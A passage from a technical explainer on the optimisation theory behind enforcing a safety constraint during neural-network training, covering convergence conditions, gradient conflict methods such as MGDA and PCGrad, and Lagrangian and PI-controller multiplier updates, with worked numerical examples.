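Neural networks don't generally satisfy the inequality everywhere. For example, it fails at the saddle point of (ab−1)². *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) proves that very wide networks satisfy the inequality in a region around their random starting point that is large enough to contain the whole training run.

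Training can be treated as solving one equation per example, each requiring the network's output to equal its target, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss L. The output on each example has a gradient with respect to the parameters. The tangent kernel K is the table of dot products between these gradients, with a row and a column for each example. If e is the list of errors, the squared length of the loss gradient is eᵀKe. This is at least the smallest eigenvalue of K times ‖e‖², so that eigenvalue serves as μ in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL.

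Suppose there are two examples whose output gradients are perpendicular and have length 1. Then K has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, μ = 1, and a training step can correct either error without affecting the other. If the two gradients are identical, every entry of K is 1 and its smallest eigenvalue is 0. Any small step that raises one output raises the other equally, so training gets stuck when one output is too high and the other too low by the same amount. This happens when the task data and the safety data contain contradictory answers to the same request.

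The smallest eigenvalue of K stays positive in wide networks for two reasons. First, it is positive with high probability at a random start if the training inputs are sufficiently distinct. Second, K barely changes during training, because each output combines many small contributions and the network can fit the data by changing each one only slightly. Within a ball of fixed radius around the start, the eigenvalue changes by an amount proportional to 1/√(width). Liu and colleagues show that a ball with a radius proportional to 1/μ contains a zero-loss solution and that gradient descent from its centre converges to one. If the network is wide enough, the eigenvalue stays positive throughout that ball.

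### How far large models are from these assumptions

The proof requires a squared-error loss, random starting weights with a particular scaling, smooth neurons and more parameters than equations. Liu and colleagues expect the result to extend to ReLU neurons, a popular type that outputs zero when its weighted input is negative, but their proof doesn't cover them. Language models usually train on a log loss instead, and safety training usually starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text rather than from random weights.

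A network that chooses among c classes has to solve c equations per prediction. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text, a safety set of 10,000 answers, each 200 pieces long, therefore produces 200 billion equations. That is more than many models have parameters, and the original training text produces far more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large models may have no solution that fits their data exactly. They propose a weaker assumption, that the inequality holds until the loss falls to some threshold, and prove convergence only down to about that threshold. If the threshold for a combined loss is high, the safety loss can still be large when training reaches it.

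The required width is another obstacle. According to *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues, 2024), the weakest known condition is a width of about n^1.5 for n training examples. Ignoring constants, a network trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST would need a layer of about 15 million neurons. With 784 pixels per image, that layer alone would have more than 11 billion parameters.

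Islamov and colleagues also measured how well the inequality describes actual training runs. For a three-layer LSTM, an older type of language model, the constant μ would have to be between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Even if β were only 1, halving the excess loss at the guaranteed rate would take roughly 7 to 70 million steps. Real training is much faster, so the theory doesn't explain its success. In a small classification problem with known saddle points, the team found gradients near zero while the loss was still high, which contradicts the PL inequality for any μ. They propose a condition that allows saddle points and local minima, but its convergence guarantees are weaker.

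### Proofs that training misses the minimum

Some recent results are negative. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves that, for fully connected ReLU networks trained with a squared-error loss, the probability of failing to reach the lowest possible loss approaches 1 as the networks grow. The result covers SGD and many of its variants, including Adam, which scales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares.

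The cause is inactive neurons. If a ReLU neuron in the first layer receives a negative weighted input for every possible example, it always outputs zero. A small change to its parameters then doesn't affect the network's output, so their gradient is zero and gradient-based steps never change them. For a single input between 0 and 1, a neuron whose weight and offset are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution has a 3 in 8 chance of being inactive. A layer of 20 such neurons has a more than 99% chance of containing at least three inactive ones.

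Do and colleagues then prove that a network with at least three inactive neurons cannot match the lowest loss available to the full network, if that loss is above zero. In a network with one hidden layer, for example, three spare ReLU neurons can produce a narrow spike at a single training input and so reduce an error there, which they cannot do while inactive.

This result is compatible with the theorems about wide networks because it requires the lowest loss to be positive, while those theorems concern data that the network can fit exactly. With such data, the remaining neurons can still bring the loss to zero when a few are inactive. A wide enough network can fit any fixed set of distinct inputs, so as networks grow wider, the assumption of Do and colleagues can hold only if the data set grows too.

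Language models also have a positive lowest loss, but their architecture and loss differ from those of the networks in the proof. Do and colleagues stress that SGD may still reach a loss close to the minimum, and they do not estimate the gap. If the gap is tiny, training may get close enough for the constraint to hold. But a small excess loss can come with a larger violation. For example, the loss (θ−2)² + 2θ equals (θ−1)² + 3, so its minimum is exactly at the limit θ = 1. At θ = 1.1 the loss is only 0.01 above the minimum, while the violation is 0.1.

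### Noise at the constraint boundary

Even on this simple loss, SGD doesn't settle at θ = 1 if the step size stays constant and the gradients remain noisy. Karimi and colleagues prove a general upper bound under the PL inequality, with the expected excess loss falling at a linear rate to a floor proportional to the step size. In *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods*, Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen (2024) prove that Adam's parameters do not converge to any point, even on simple quadratic losses, if the step size stays above some positive level, the minibatches stay bounded in size and the examples differ from one another.

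The cause is the same minibatch noise that keeps plain SGD moving near a minimum. Adam could avoid this effect if the running average of its squared gradients grew without limit, because it divides each step by the square root of that average. Dereich and colleagues rule this out by proving that the parameters stay bounded. Their theorem is compatible with the zero-loss results, since minibatch noise disappears where every example's gradient is zero. It also does not rule out convergence when the developer lowers the step size towards zero.

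For (θ−2)² + 2θ, the size of the fluctuations is easy to calculate. The slope is 2(θ−1). Let u = θ − 1 be the distance above the limit, and let the gradient noise have a standard deviation of 1. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies u by 0.8 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Once the variance v of u has stabilised, it satisfies

v = 0.64v + 0.01, so v ≈ 0.028

and the standard deviation is about 0.17. If the noise is symmetric, θ is above the limit half the time. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary late step therefore has an even chance of getting an infeasible model, although the minimum of the loss satisfies the constraint.

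Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers the standard deviation to about 0.05. Averaging θ over the last 1,000 steps at the original step size lowers it further, to about 0.016. Both changes make violations smaller, but the chance of a violation remains one half because the fluctuations are still centred on the limit. With ten such limits and independent noise, all ten hold at only about one step in a thousand.

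A safety margin moves the centre. Raising the penalty weight puts the minimum of (θ−2)² + λθ at 2 − λ/2, below the limit. For normally distributed noise and a step size of 0.1, the results are:

| Penalty weight λ | Minimum | Share of steps above the limit | Average task loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.03 |
| 2.33 | 0.83 | 16% | 1.39 |
| 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.3% | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.13% | 2.28 |

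Each row adds a margin of one standard deviation. With a margin of three standard deviations, all ten limits in the earlier example would hold at about 98.7% of steps, but the average task loss for each parameter would be more than twice as high as without a margin.

A smaller step size allows a smaller margin, which adds less to the task loss. At a step size of 0.01, a margin of three standard deviations is only 0.15, and the average task loss is 1.33 instead of 2.28. Training is slower, however, because each step closes 2% of the remaining distance to the minimum instead of 20%. A developer could therefore train with large steps first and reduce the step size towards the end. A formula this simple can't give the right margin for a real network, but measuring the harm rate at many late steps would show how much it fluctuates.

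## When the safety gradient and the task gradient conflict

The convergence theorems for SGD treat the combined loss as a single function, but the total may fall at every step while the safety loss rises.

### How a task step raises the safety loss

For a small change d in the parameters, the first-order expansion of the safety loss is

L_safe(θ + d) ≈ L_safe(θ) + ∇L_safe(θ) · d

A gradient step on the task loss alone, d = −α∇L_task(θ), changes the safety loss by about −α · (∇L_safe · ∇L_task). If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, the safety loss increases. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call such gradients conflicting. The angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

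Suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇L_task = (2, 0) and ∇L_safe = (−1, 1) at the current point. Their inner product is −2, and the angle between them is 135 degrees. A gradient descent step on the task loss with step size α = 0.1 lowers the task loss by about 0.4 and raises the safety loss by about 0.2.

If the task gradient is (2, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), adding the safety loss with weight λ gives a combined gradient of (2−λ, λ). To first order, a gradient step lowers the task loss at a rate of 4 − 2λ and the safety loss at a rate of 2λ − 2, so both fall only if λ is between 1 and 2. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) derives the equivalent range for any pair of conflicting gradients. The range depends on the angle between the gradients and their relative lengths, so it shifts during training and a fixed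 weight can fall outside it. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no weight lowers both losses.

The safety and task gradients can conflict even at the best feasible solution, so conflict isn't a defect in itself. With the task loss (θ−2)² and the requirement θ ≤ 1, the best feasible point is θ = 1, where the task slope is −2 and the slope of the constrained quantity is 1. These slopes must have opposite signs, because otherwise the task loss could fall further without breaking the limit. Yu and colleagues say that the plain average of the gradients should be the right direction in principle. They attribute slow training to conflict combined with a large difference in gradient length and high curvature.

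### Pareto-stationary points

A point is Pareto-stationary if no direction lowers both losses to first order. With two losses, this requires that one gradient be zero or that the two point in exactly opposite directions. Otherwise, scaling both gradients to length 1, adding them and stepping against the sum lowers both losses. At any stationary point of the combined loss L_task + λL_safe with λ > 0, ∇L_task = −λ∇L_safe, so the point is Pareto-stationary.

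Pareto stationarity doesn't depend on the permitted level, so a Pareto-stationary point may be infeasible. In the example with θ ≤ 1, lowering the constrained quantity means lowering θ, which raises the task loss whenever θ is below 2. Every θ up to 2 is therefore Pareto-stationary, including 1.5, which exceeds the limit by 0.5. A method that only takes steps that improve both losses will never move from 1.5 to the limit, because that would raise the task loss from 0.25 to 1.

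Even where such steps exist, they may not bring the harm rate down to the required limit. For example, if the limit is 0.001 and the rate falls from 0.01 to 0.006, 0.004 and 0.003, halving its distance to 0.002 with each step, it will keep falling but always stay above 0.002.

### A violation that no weight repairs

A large enough weight would move the parameter from 1.5 to the limit in that example. Sometimes no weight helps, because the constrained quantity has a dip of its own above the permitted level. Take the constraint

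v(θ) = (θ²−1)² + 0.3(θ+1) ≤ 0

Only values of θ from about −1.07 to −1 satisfy the constraint. Gradient descent on v alone, starting at θ = 1.5 with small steps, reduces v from about 2.31 to about 0.59 and stops near θ = 0.96, where the slope is zero. Further left, v rises to about 1.31 near θ = 0.08 before it falls to zero at θ = −1.

Adding the task loss (θ−2)² pulls θ to the right. Gradient descent on (θ−2)² + λ · max(0, v(θ)) from the same start ends with v at about 0.74 for λ = 1, 0.597 for λ = 10, and 0.594 for λ = 100. Larger values of λ bring θ closer to the bottom of the dip, but v never falls below 0.594 in the dip.

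Premise 1 holds in this example, so the failure comes from premise 2. For λ = 100, the combined loss has its minimum of 9 at θ = −1, which is feasible, but training stops where the loss is about 60. Escaping would require climbing a hill about 74 units high, compared with about 10 for λ = 10. Gradient noise also grows with λ, so the higher hill doesn't necessarily make escape less likely. Starting from θ = −0.5 avoids the problem, but nobody training a large network knows which starting points are on the right side of such a hill.

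### Steps that improve both losses

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, chooses new weights at every step. It picks the w between 0 and 1 that makes the average w∇L_task + (1−w)∇L_safe shortest, then steps against that average. For the gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the shortest average has w = 0.4 and equals (0.2, 0.6). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.4, so a step with α = 0.1 lowers both losses by about 0.04. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted the method to deep networks, with an approximation that makes the extra computation negligible.

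With exact gradients and suitable step sizes, MGDA keeps improving all the losses until it reaches a Pareto-stationary point, as *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) explains. If the losses are convex, the limit is also a weak Pareto minimiser, meaning no other parameters make every loss lower. According to the survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), methods of this kind guarantee only Pareto stationarity for neural networks. Recent work, including *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026), still uses the same stopping condition. In the example with θ ≤ 1, MGDA started at 1.5 would stop before its first step.

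PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If the inner product is negative, it replaces the task gradient with

∇L_task − [(∇L_task · ∇L_safe) / ‖∇L_safe‖²] · ∇L_safe

which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. It changes the safety gradient in the same way, using the original task gradient, and adds the two results. In the two-parameter example, the altered gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their sum is (1, 2). A step with α = 0.1 lowers the task loss by about 0.2 and the safety loss by about 0.1.

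For two convex losses whose sum is β-smooth, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad with a step size of at most 1/β converges either to the minimum of the sum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. Without convexity, the first outcome is only a point where the gradient of the sum is nearly zero. The bound also loosens as the gradients approach opposition, and is about 50 times larger if their cosine can fall to −0.99 than if they are perpendicular. For more than two losses, the convex result also assumes that the altered step stays within 60 degrees of the gradient of the sum. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) attributes the difficulty of analysing PCGrad in general to the lack of a clear objective for each step.

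PCGrad stops when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which can make it worse than the fixed weight it replaces. At θ = 1.5 with a penalty weight of 2, the task slope is −1 and the weighted safety slope is 2. Ordinary gradient descent lowers θ towards the limit, while PCGrad projects both slopes to zero and leaves θ unchanged. Yu and colleagues argue that minibatch gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposite in practice. That is plausible in a model with many parameters, but noise can also move the parameters in the wrong direction.

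Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that MGDA's result is biased because it computes its weights from the same noisy gradients that it then combines. Suppose MGDA is at θ = 1.5 with an exact task slope of −1. Dangerous requests are rare, so half the minibatches give a safety slope of 3 and half give −1, which averages to the true slope of 1. When the estimate is 3, the slopes conflict and θ does not move. When it is −1, both slopes are negative, so MGDA raises θ. Over many steps θ drifts to 2, the task optimum, as if there were no safety loss. SGD on the combined loss with a safety weight of 2 averages the same estimates correctly and moves towards 1.

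### Giving the constraint priority

Gong, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization*, propose dynamic barrier descent, which uses the permitted level in every step. Let g be the constrained quantity and e the amount by which it exceeds its level, negative when there is slack. In the simplest version, the method steps against

d = ∇L_task + λₜ∇g, with λₜ = max(0, (e − ∇L_task · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²)

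Of all directions with ∇g · d ≥ e, this is the one closest to the task gradient. The condition makes g fall when it is above its level and limits how fast it can rise when there is slack. With the gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the formula gives:

| Excess over the level, e | Weight λₜ | Rate at which g falls | Rate at which the task loss falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
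| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| −2 or less | 0 | −2 | 4 |

A negative rate means that the loss increases. In the first row, the violation is so large that the method increases the task loss to reduce it. MGDA and PCGrad are designed to avoid such an increase. In the last two rows, the method uses up slack in the safety constraint to lower the task loss.

For the requirement θ ≤ 1 and the task loss (θ−2)², the rule simplifies to d = θ − 1 for any θ below 3. With α = 0.1, each step moves θ a tenth of the way to the limit from either side, and the developer doesn't have to find the weight. No fixed weight solves the earlier cosine example, but this method does from any start strictly between 0 and π/2 if the steps are small enough.

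Gong and colleagues prove that the violation never increases, that a run stays in the feasible region once it gets there, and that the task loss keeps falling inside it. If λₜ stays bounded outside the feasible region, the run also gets arbitrarily close to satisfying the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum: the constraint holds, the gradients balance as ∇L_task = −μ∇g for some μ ≥ 0, and μ is zero if the constraint has slack. The proofs are for a single constraint and assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so they don't cover minibatch training.

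They also require the gradient of g to stay away from zero wherever the run may violate the constraint. Gong and colleagues warn that the method can otherwise get stuck at an infeasible local minimum, and the function v has one near θ = 0.96. The main guarantee is a disadvantage in this example, because a method that never lets the violation increase cannot leave that minimum.

In one experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on 5,000 records from a census data set to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They minimised a measure of unfairness between men and women while limiting the prediction loss, and varied the limit to trace a trade-off curve. Descent on weighted sums of the two, with 20 fixed weights, found a worse curve. The points on the better curve were local maxima of the weighted sum, as in the cosine example.

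### Projection in safe reinforcement learning

Hao and colleagues train a policy, the rule by which a reinforcement-learning agent chooses its actions, by projecting the task and risk gradients as PCGrad does and then weighting each result in inverse proportion to the length of its original gradient. They prove that one such step strictly increases the expected reward and strictly lowers the risk. The proof assumes that the gradients are exact and conflict without being exactly opposite, that the expected reward and the risk are both smooth, and that the step size is below 1/(2β), where β is the larger of the two smoothness constants.

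The angle between the gradients affects the improvement but not the permitted step size. To first order, the improvement is proportional to the squared sine of the angle, so it is about 66 times smaller at 175 degrees than at 135. When the gradients are almost opposite, the algorithm follows only the risk gradient, and the guarantee for the task no longer holds.

The risk measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives later violations less weight. In its simplest form, with a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur after 100 steps gives a risk of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The measured risk can therefore fall when violations happen later, even if they are just as frequent.

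A second theorem shows that, over a whole run, the risk gets within any chosen tolerance of its lowest achievable value after finitely many steps and stays there. The theorem assumes gradient domination, a condition related to the PL inequality, under which the risk gradient can be zero only where the risk is lowest. Hao and colleagues cite a proof of such a condition for policies stored as a finite table of probabilities, but not for neural networks. If the lowest achievable risk is 0.03 and the developer's limit is 0.01, the risk ends up near 0.03. If the limit is above the lowest achievable risk, a small enough tolerance guarantees compliance, but the algorithm may give up reward that the limit would have allowed.

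The team first tested the algorithm on a simulated car that has to brake before an obstacle. The car stopped in time from all 15 starting states, at an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. Constrained policy optimisation, an older method, also stopped the car in time, but its average cost was 39.44% above the optimum. Three other methods each failed from at least one starting state.

On four simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, the algorithm violated the constraints in 4.91%, 0.48%, 0.30% and 4.49% of episodes. Its rate was the lowest on three tasks and close to the lowest on the other. On the task with the 4.49% rate, three other methods earned more reward but violated the constraints more often. The policies were neural networks trained on sampled gradients, so neither theorem applied. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of projection, because the algorithm uses a new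 risk measure. Gu and colleagues' method also projects gradients, but it violated the constraints in 42.79% of episodes on the first task.

Gu and colleagues do use the cost limit, by setting a band around it. The agent follows only the safety gradient when the cost is above the band, only the reward gradient when it is below, and a combination of the two when it is inside, with projection if they conflict. In one simulated walking task, the cost settled at the limit when the band narrowed during training. They also report better reward and safety than with PCGrad-style projection, but their formula for that baseline projects only one of the two gradients, so the comparison is weak evidence about PCGrad itself.

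### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, the safety gradients can also conflict with one another. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation illustrated, the lane-keeping and collision constraints push the policy in nearly the same direction, while the lane-keeping and minimum-speed constraints push it in opposite directions.

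Existing methods add up all the constraint gradients, pick one at random, or use only the gradient of the most violated constraint. Gradient shaping goes through the constraints in random order and drops any whose gradient is too similar or too opposed to one it has already kept. It then picks one of the kept gradients at random and scales it by the fraction of constraints that were kept. Yao and colleagues report better safety and reward on simulated robots with limits on collisions, high speed and low speed.

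Their convergence theorem bounds the average squared length of the shaped safety gradient. Part of the bound shrinks as training gets longer, but another part equals G² times the average number of constraints dropped per step, where G is the greatest length of any constraint's gradient. If the method drops one constraint per step on average, the bound never falls below G². Even a bound of zero would establish only stationarity, not that the constraints are satisfied, and a step that drops a conflicting constraint can increase its violation.

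## Lagrange multipliers in place of fixed weights

Projection and gradient shaping change the direction of each training step. Lagrangian methods keep the ordinary gradients and instead adjust the weight on the constrained loss, called a multiplier. The developer sets a limit on that loss rather than a fixed weight, and the multiplier rises while the loss is above the limit and falls while it is below.

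### Descent on the parameters, ascent on the multiplier

For a task loss L_task, a constrained quantity g and a permitted level r, the Lagrangian is

L(θ, μ) = L_task(θ) + μ · (g(θ) − r)

where μ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. The slope of the Lagrangian in μ is the excess g(θ) − r. Each round of training takes an ascent step on μ and then a descent step on θ:

μ ← max(0, μ + η · (g(θ) − r))

θ ← θ − α · (∇L_task(θ) + μ∇g(θ))

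Take the task loss (θ−2)² with the requirement θ ≤ 1, and suppose the model has already learned the task alone, so training starts at θ = 2 with μ = 0. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, the run goes as follows:

| Round | Multiplier μ | Parameter θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 3.55 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.49 | 1.03 |
| 19 | 1.69 | 1.11 |

Each swing is about a third the size of the one before, and the run settles at θ = 1 and μ = 2. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, attribute the overshoot to plain ascent adding up past violations. By round 6, θ meets the requirement, but the multiplier has grown to 3.55. It takes several rounds to come down, and in that time training pushes θ further below the limit than necessary. They also recommend updating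 the multiplier first and using its new value for the parameter step, which takes no extra computation. In this example, the swings die out about twice as fast as they would if both steps used the old values.

The end point θ = 1, μ = 2 satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions that dynamic barrier descent is also designed to satisfy. They require feasible parameters, balanced gradients, and a nonnegative multiplier that is zero if the constraint has slack. Any point that satisfies them is a global optimum if the problem is convex, but may not even be a local optimum if it is non-convex.

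Some problems have an optimum but no finite multiplier. For convex problems, Slater's condition rules this out by requiring that some parameters satisfy every inequality constraint strictly. The constraint (θ−1)² ≤ 0 fails this condition because only θ = 1 satisfies it, and only with equality. The slope of (θ−1)² is zero at θ = 1, so no finite multiplier can balance the task loss's slope of −2, and gradient ascent keeps raising μ. A limit of exactly zero harmful answers also fails Slater's condition, because no model can have a harm rate below zero.

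### The duality gap

For a given multiplier, let d(μ) be the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all parameters. This value never exceeds the best feasible task loss, because at feasible parameters the term μ · (g(θ) − r) is zero or negative. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that maximizes this lower bound. The duality gap is the difference between the best feasible task loss and the highest lower bound.

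In the example with θ ≤ 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at θ = 2 − μ/2, which gives d(μ) = μ − μ²/4. Its maximum is 1, at μ = 2, and the best feasible task loss is also 1, so the duality gap is zero. Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro (2021), in *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning*, note that the gap is zero for every convex problem that meets Slater's condition, and that d is concave however irregular the losses are. Finding the best multiplier is therefore a well-behaved problem, provided that one can minimise the Lagrangian for each multiplier tried.

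The earlier cosine example, with task loss cos x and the constraint sin x ≤ 0.5, has a large duality gap. The Lagrangian is lowest at one end of the interval, where it equals 1 − 0.5μ or 0.5μ. The smaller of these values is highest at μ = 1, where both are 0.5. The best feasible task loss is 0.866, so the gap is 0.366.

Training a neural network is also a non-convex problem, but its duality gap can be much smaller. Most losses are convex in the network's outputs even though they are non-convex in its parameters. For example, the loss (ab−1)² has a saddle point as a function of the parameters a and b, but is a parabola as a function of the output ab. With such losses, the constrained problem would be convex if training could choose any function from inputs to outputs. Chamon and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the gap is zero when optimizing over all functions, even if the losses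 are non-convex in the outputs. A network cannot represent every function, but a sufficiently expressive one can approximate each closely, and any gap comes only from the functions it cannot represent.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, give the resulting bound for losses that are convex in the outputs:

P* − D* ≤ Mν · (1 + ‖μ̃‖₁)

Here P* is the lowest task loss that feasible parameters can achieve, and D* is the highest value of the dual function. Every function in the function space is within distance ν of one the network can represent. M limits how fast the losses change as the function changes. The last term, ‖μ̃‖₁, is the sum of the optimal multipliers for the problem with every limit tightened by Mν, and it is large when meeting the constraints raises the task loss a lot. With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that sum to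 4, the gap is at most 0.05.

Nobody can compute ν for a large network, so the bound gives a reason to expect a small gap but can't be used to calculate its size. The bound also assumes that the Lagrangian is minimised exactly for each multiplier. For a network, this is the same kind of non-convex problem as minimising a combined loss, so premise 2 is as uncertain as before.

### From the right multiplier to feasible parameters

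Even a duality gap of zero doesn't guarantee a feasible model. Suppose the task loss is −θ for θ between 0 and 1, and the requirement is θ ≤ 0.5. This problem is convex and meets Slater's condition, and its optimal multiplier is 1. At that multiplier the Lagrangian is −θ + (θ − 0.5), which equals −0.5 for every θ. An algorithm that minimises it may therefore return θ = 1, which violates the requirement by 0.5. Any smaller multiplier gives θ = 1 and any larger one gives θ = 0, so no multiplier makes the correct solution, θ = 0.5, the unique minimiser.

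Elenter and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. They used COMPAS, a data set of past offences, to train a small network to predict whether a person would reoffend. The constraints limited how much the prediction could change when the person's recorded gender or race changed and nothing else did. After accuracy settled, about halfway through training, each constraint but one was violated in 30 to 45% of iterations, and at least one was violated in 85% of them. One would expect a figure near 85% if the constraints moved in and out of violation separately, since four independent constraints, each violated 38% of the time, would give about that result. A developer who stopped this run at an arbitrary moment would probably have got an infeasible model.

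Their main theorem limits how large such violations can be. It compares the network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers with the best feasible function. For every constraint, the constrained quantities of the two differ by at most

M · [1 + κ(1+Δ)] · √(2m · (Mν/s) · (1 + ‖μ*‖₁))

where m is the number of constraints, μ* contains the network's optimal multipliers, and Δ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for the network or for the function space, whichever is larger. The number s is the least curvature of the task loss as a function of the outputs. The factor κ grows when the losses curve much more sharply in some directions than s, or when the constraints' gradients come close to being redundant. Since the best function is feasible, the bound also limits the network's violation.

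Elenter and colleagues assume that:

- all the losses are convex and smooth in the outputs, and the task loss curves upwards in every direction, which excludes the loss −θ;
- some function satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and by more than the solutions under comparison do;
- the gradients of the constraints are linearly independent at the best function;
- the network covers the function space to within ν.

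The violation bound shrinks with the square root of ν, while the gap bound shrinks with ν. Suppose that there is one constraint, that M, κ and s all equal 1, and that each sum of multipliers is 1. The gap is then at most 2ν and the violation at most 6√ν. For ν = 0.01, these bounds are 0.02 and 0.6. Guaranteeing a violation below 0.001 would require ν of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A network can therefore have a tight bound on the gap in the problem's value even when the bound on its constraint violation is too loose to guarantee much about feasibility.

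The direction of the effect is still useful, because it means a larger network makes the constrained problem easier to solve. The researchers tested this by compressing the network's input data by different amounts, which limits the functions the model can express. As capacity increased, the final model's constraint violation fell by up to a factor of ten. The test covered only one small network on one data set, but the result fits the theory.

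The theorem covers exact minimisation at the optimal multipliers. A further result allows for imperfect minimisation and noisy estimates of the violation, though each loosens the bound. That result applies to the round with the highest dual value, which may not be the last round of training.

### Why the cosine example oscillates

The run on (θ−2)² swung back and forth but settled. Plain descent and ascent on the cosine example cannot settle at the solution, x = π/6, whatever the step sizes. At the optimal multiplier, 0.577, this point is a maximum of the Lagrangian, just as it was for a fixed weight of that size. The second derivative there is −0.866 − 0.289 = −1.155, so descent pushes x away from the solution. The multiplier reacts by pushing x back, and the question is whether the reaction is strong enough. Let u be the distance of x from π/6 and w the distance of μ from 0.577. The slope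 of sin x at π/6 is 0.866, so to first order one round of training gives

w′ = w + 0.866ηu

u′ = u + 1.155αu − 0.866αw′

The determinant of this pair of equations is 1 + 1.155α. Each round enlarges the area of any small region of (u, w) values by that factor, so some deviations from the solution must grow. The determinant does not depend on the multiplier's step size η, so tuning η cannot prevent this growth.

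Ramirez and colleagues ran plain ascent on this problem at several levels. Depending on the level, x either oscillated around the solution or stopped at an end of the interval. At the upper end, π/2, x gets stuck because the slope of sin x is zero, so the multiplier has no effect on it however large it becomes. At the lower end, the slope of cos x is zero, so once the multiplier has fallen to zero, nothing moves x back up.

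### Damping

Adding a squared-violation term changes the curvature. With g = sin x, the second derivative of (c/2)(g − 0.5)² is

c · (g′)² + c · (g − 0.5) · g″

At π/6 the second part vanishes because g = 0.5, and the first part is 0.75c because g′ = 0.866. The total curvature is therefore 0.75c − 1.155, which is positive when c exceeds about 1.54. The determinant, 1 − α(0.75c − 1.155), is then below 1, and the solution is stable if the steps are small enough. The extra term has zero value and zero slope at the solution, so adding it doesn't move the solution. The multiplier balances the task gradient there, whereas a squared penalty alone would need an infinite weight to do so.

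This combination is the augmented Lagrangian, which dates from 1969. For an inequality constraint, its usual form sets the weight on ∇g to max(0, μ + c · (g − r)), so the squared term doesn't push the model deeper into the feasible region once there is enough slack.

Engineers reach the same formula from control theory. A proportional–integral (PI) controller, the kind of device that keeps a room at a set temperature, responds both to the current error and to the sum of all past errors. Sohrabi and colleagues treat the violation as the error. In the simplest version of their method, the weight is

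κᵢ · (sum of all violations so far) + κₚ · (current violation)

where slack counts as a negative violation. The first part is the ordinary multiplier, and the second does the work of the squared term, with κₚ in the role of c. When the violation is shrinking, the second part shrinks with it and brings the weight down before the parameters overshoot.

In the example with θ ≤ 1, setting κₚ = 4 removes the swings. Starting from θ = 2 with the same step sizes as before, the parameter moves to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, halving the violation in every round. It is still above the limit after ten rounds, by about 0.001, and never reaches it. Damping makes the last iterate predictable, but a developer who needs strict compliance still has to add a small margin.

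Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the two methods produce the same sequence of parameters for equality constraints, given matching settings and starting values. For inequality constraints, the sequences can differ but have the same stable end points. Under standard regularity conditions, with a large enough damping coefficient and small enough steps, these points are exactly the strict local optima of the constrained problem. Plain descent and ascent lack this guarantee, since the cosine example has an optimum that they cannot reach.

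The minimum coefficient depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance. In the cosine example with a general level r, the threshold is (1−r²)^(−3/2), which rises from 1.54 at r = 0.5 to 4.6 at r = 0.8 and 12.1 at r = 0.9. Ramirez and colleagues used a coefficient of 12 and recovered the solution at every level they report, from 0.1 to 0.8. Choosing an enormous coefficient to be safe slows training, as very large penalty weights do. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also warn that the equivalence no longer holds if the developer takes several parameter steps between multiplier updates, because the extra steps minimise the plain Lagrangian, which may have a local maximum at the solution.

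Sohrabi and colleagues compared their controller with several popular optimisers on a classification problem with a separate constraint for each training example. They tuned every method, but only the controller converged to the right multipliers. Momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by carrying over part of each previous step, can make the overshoot worse.

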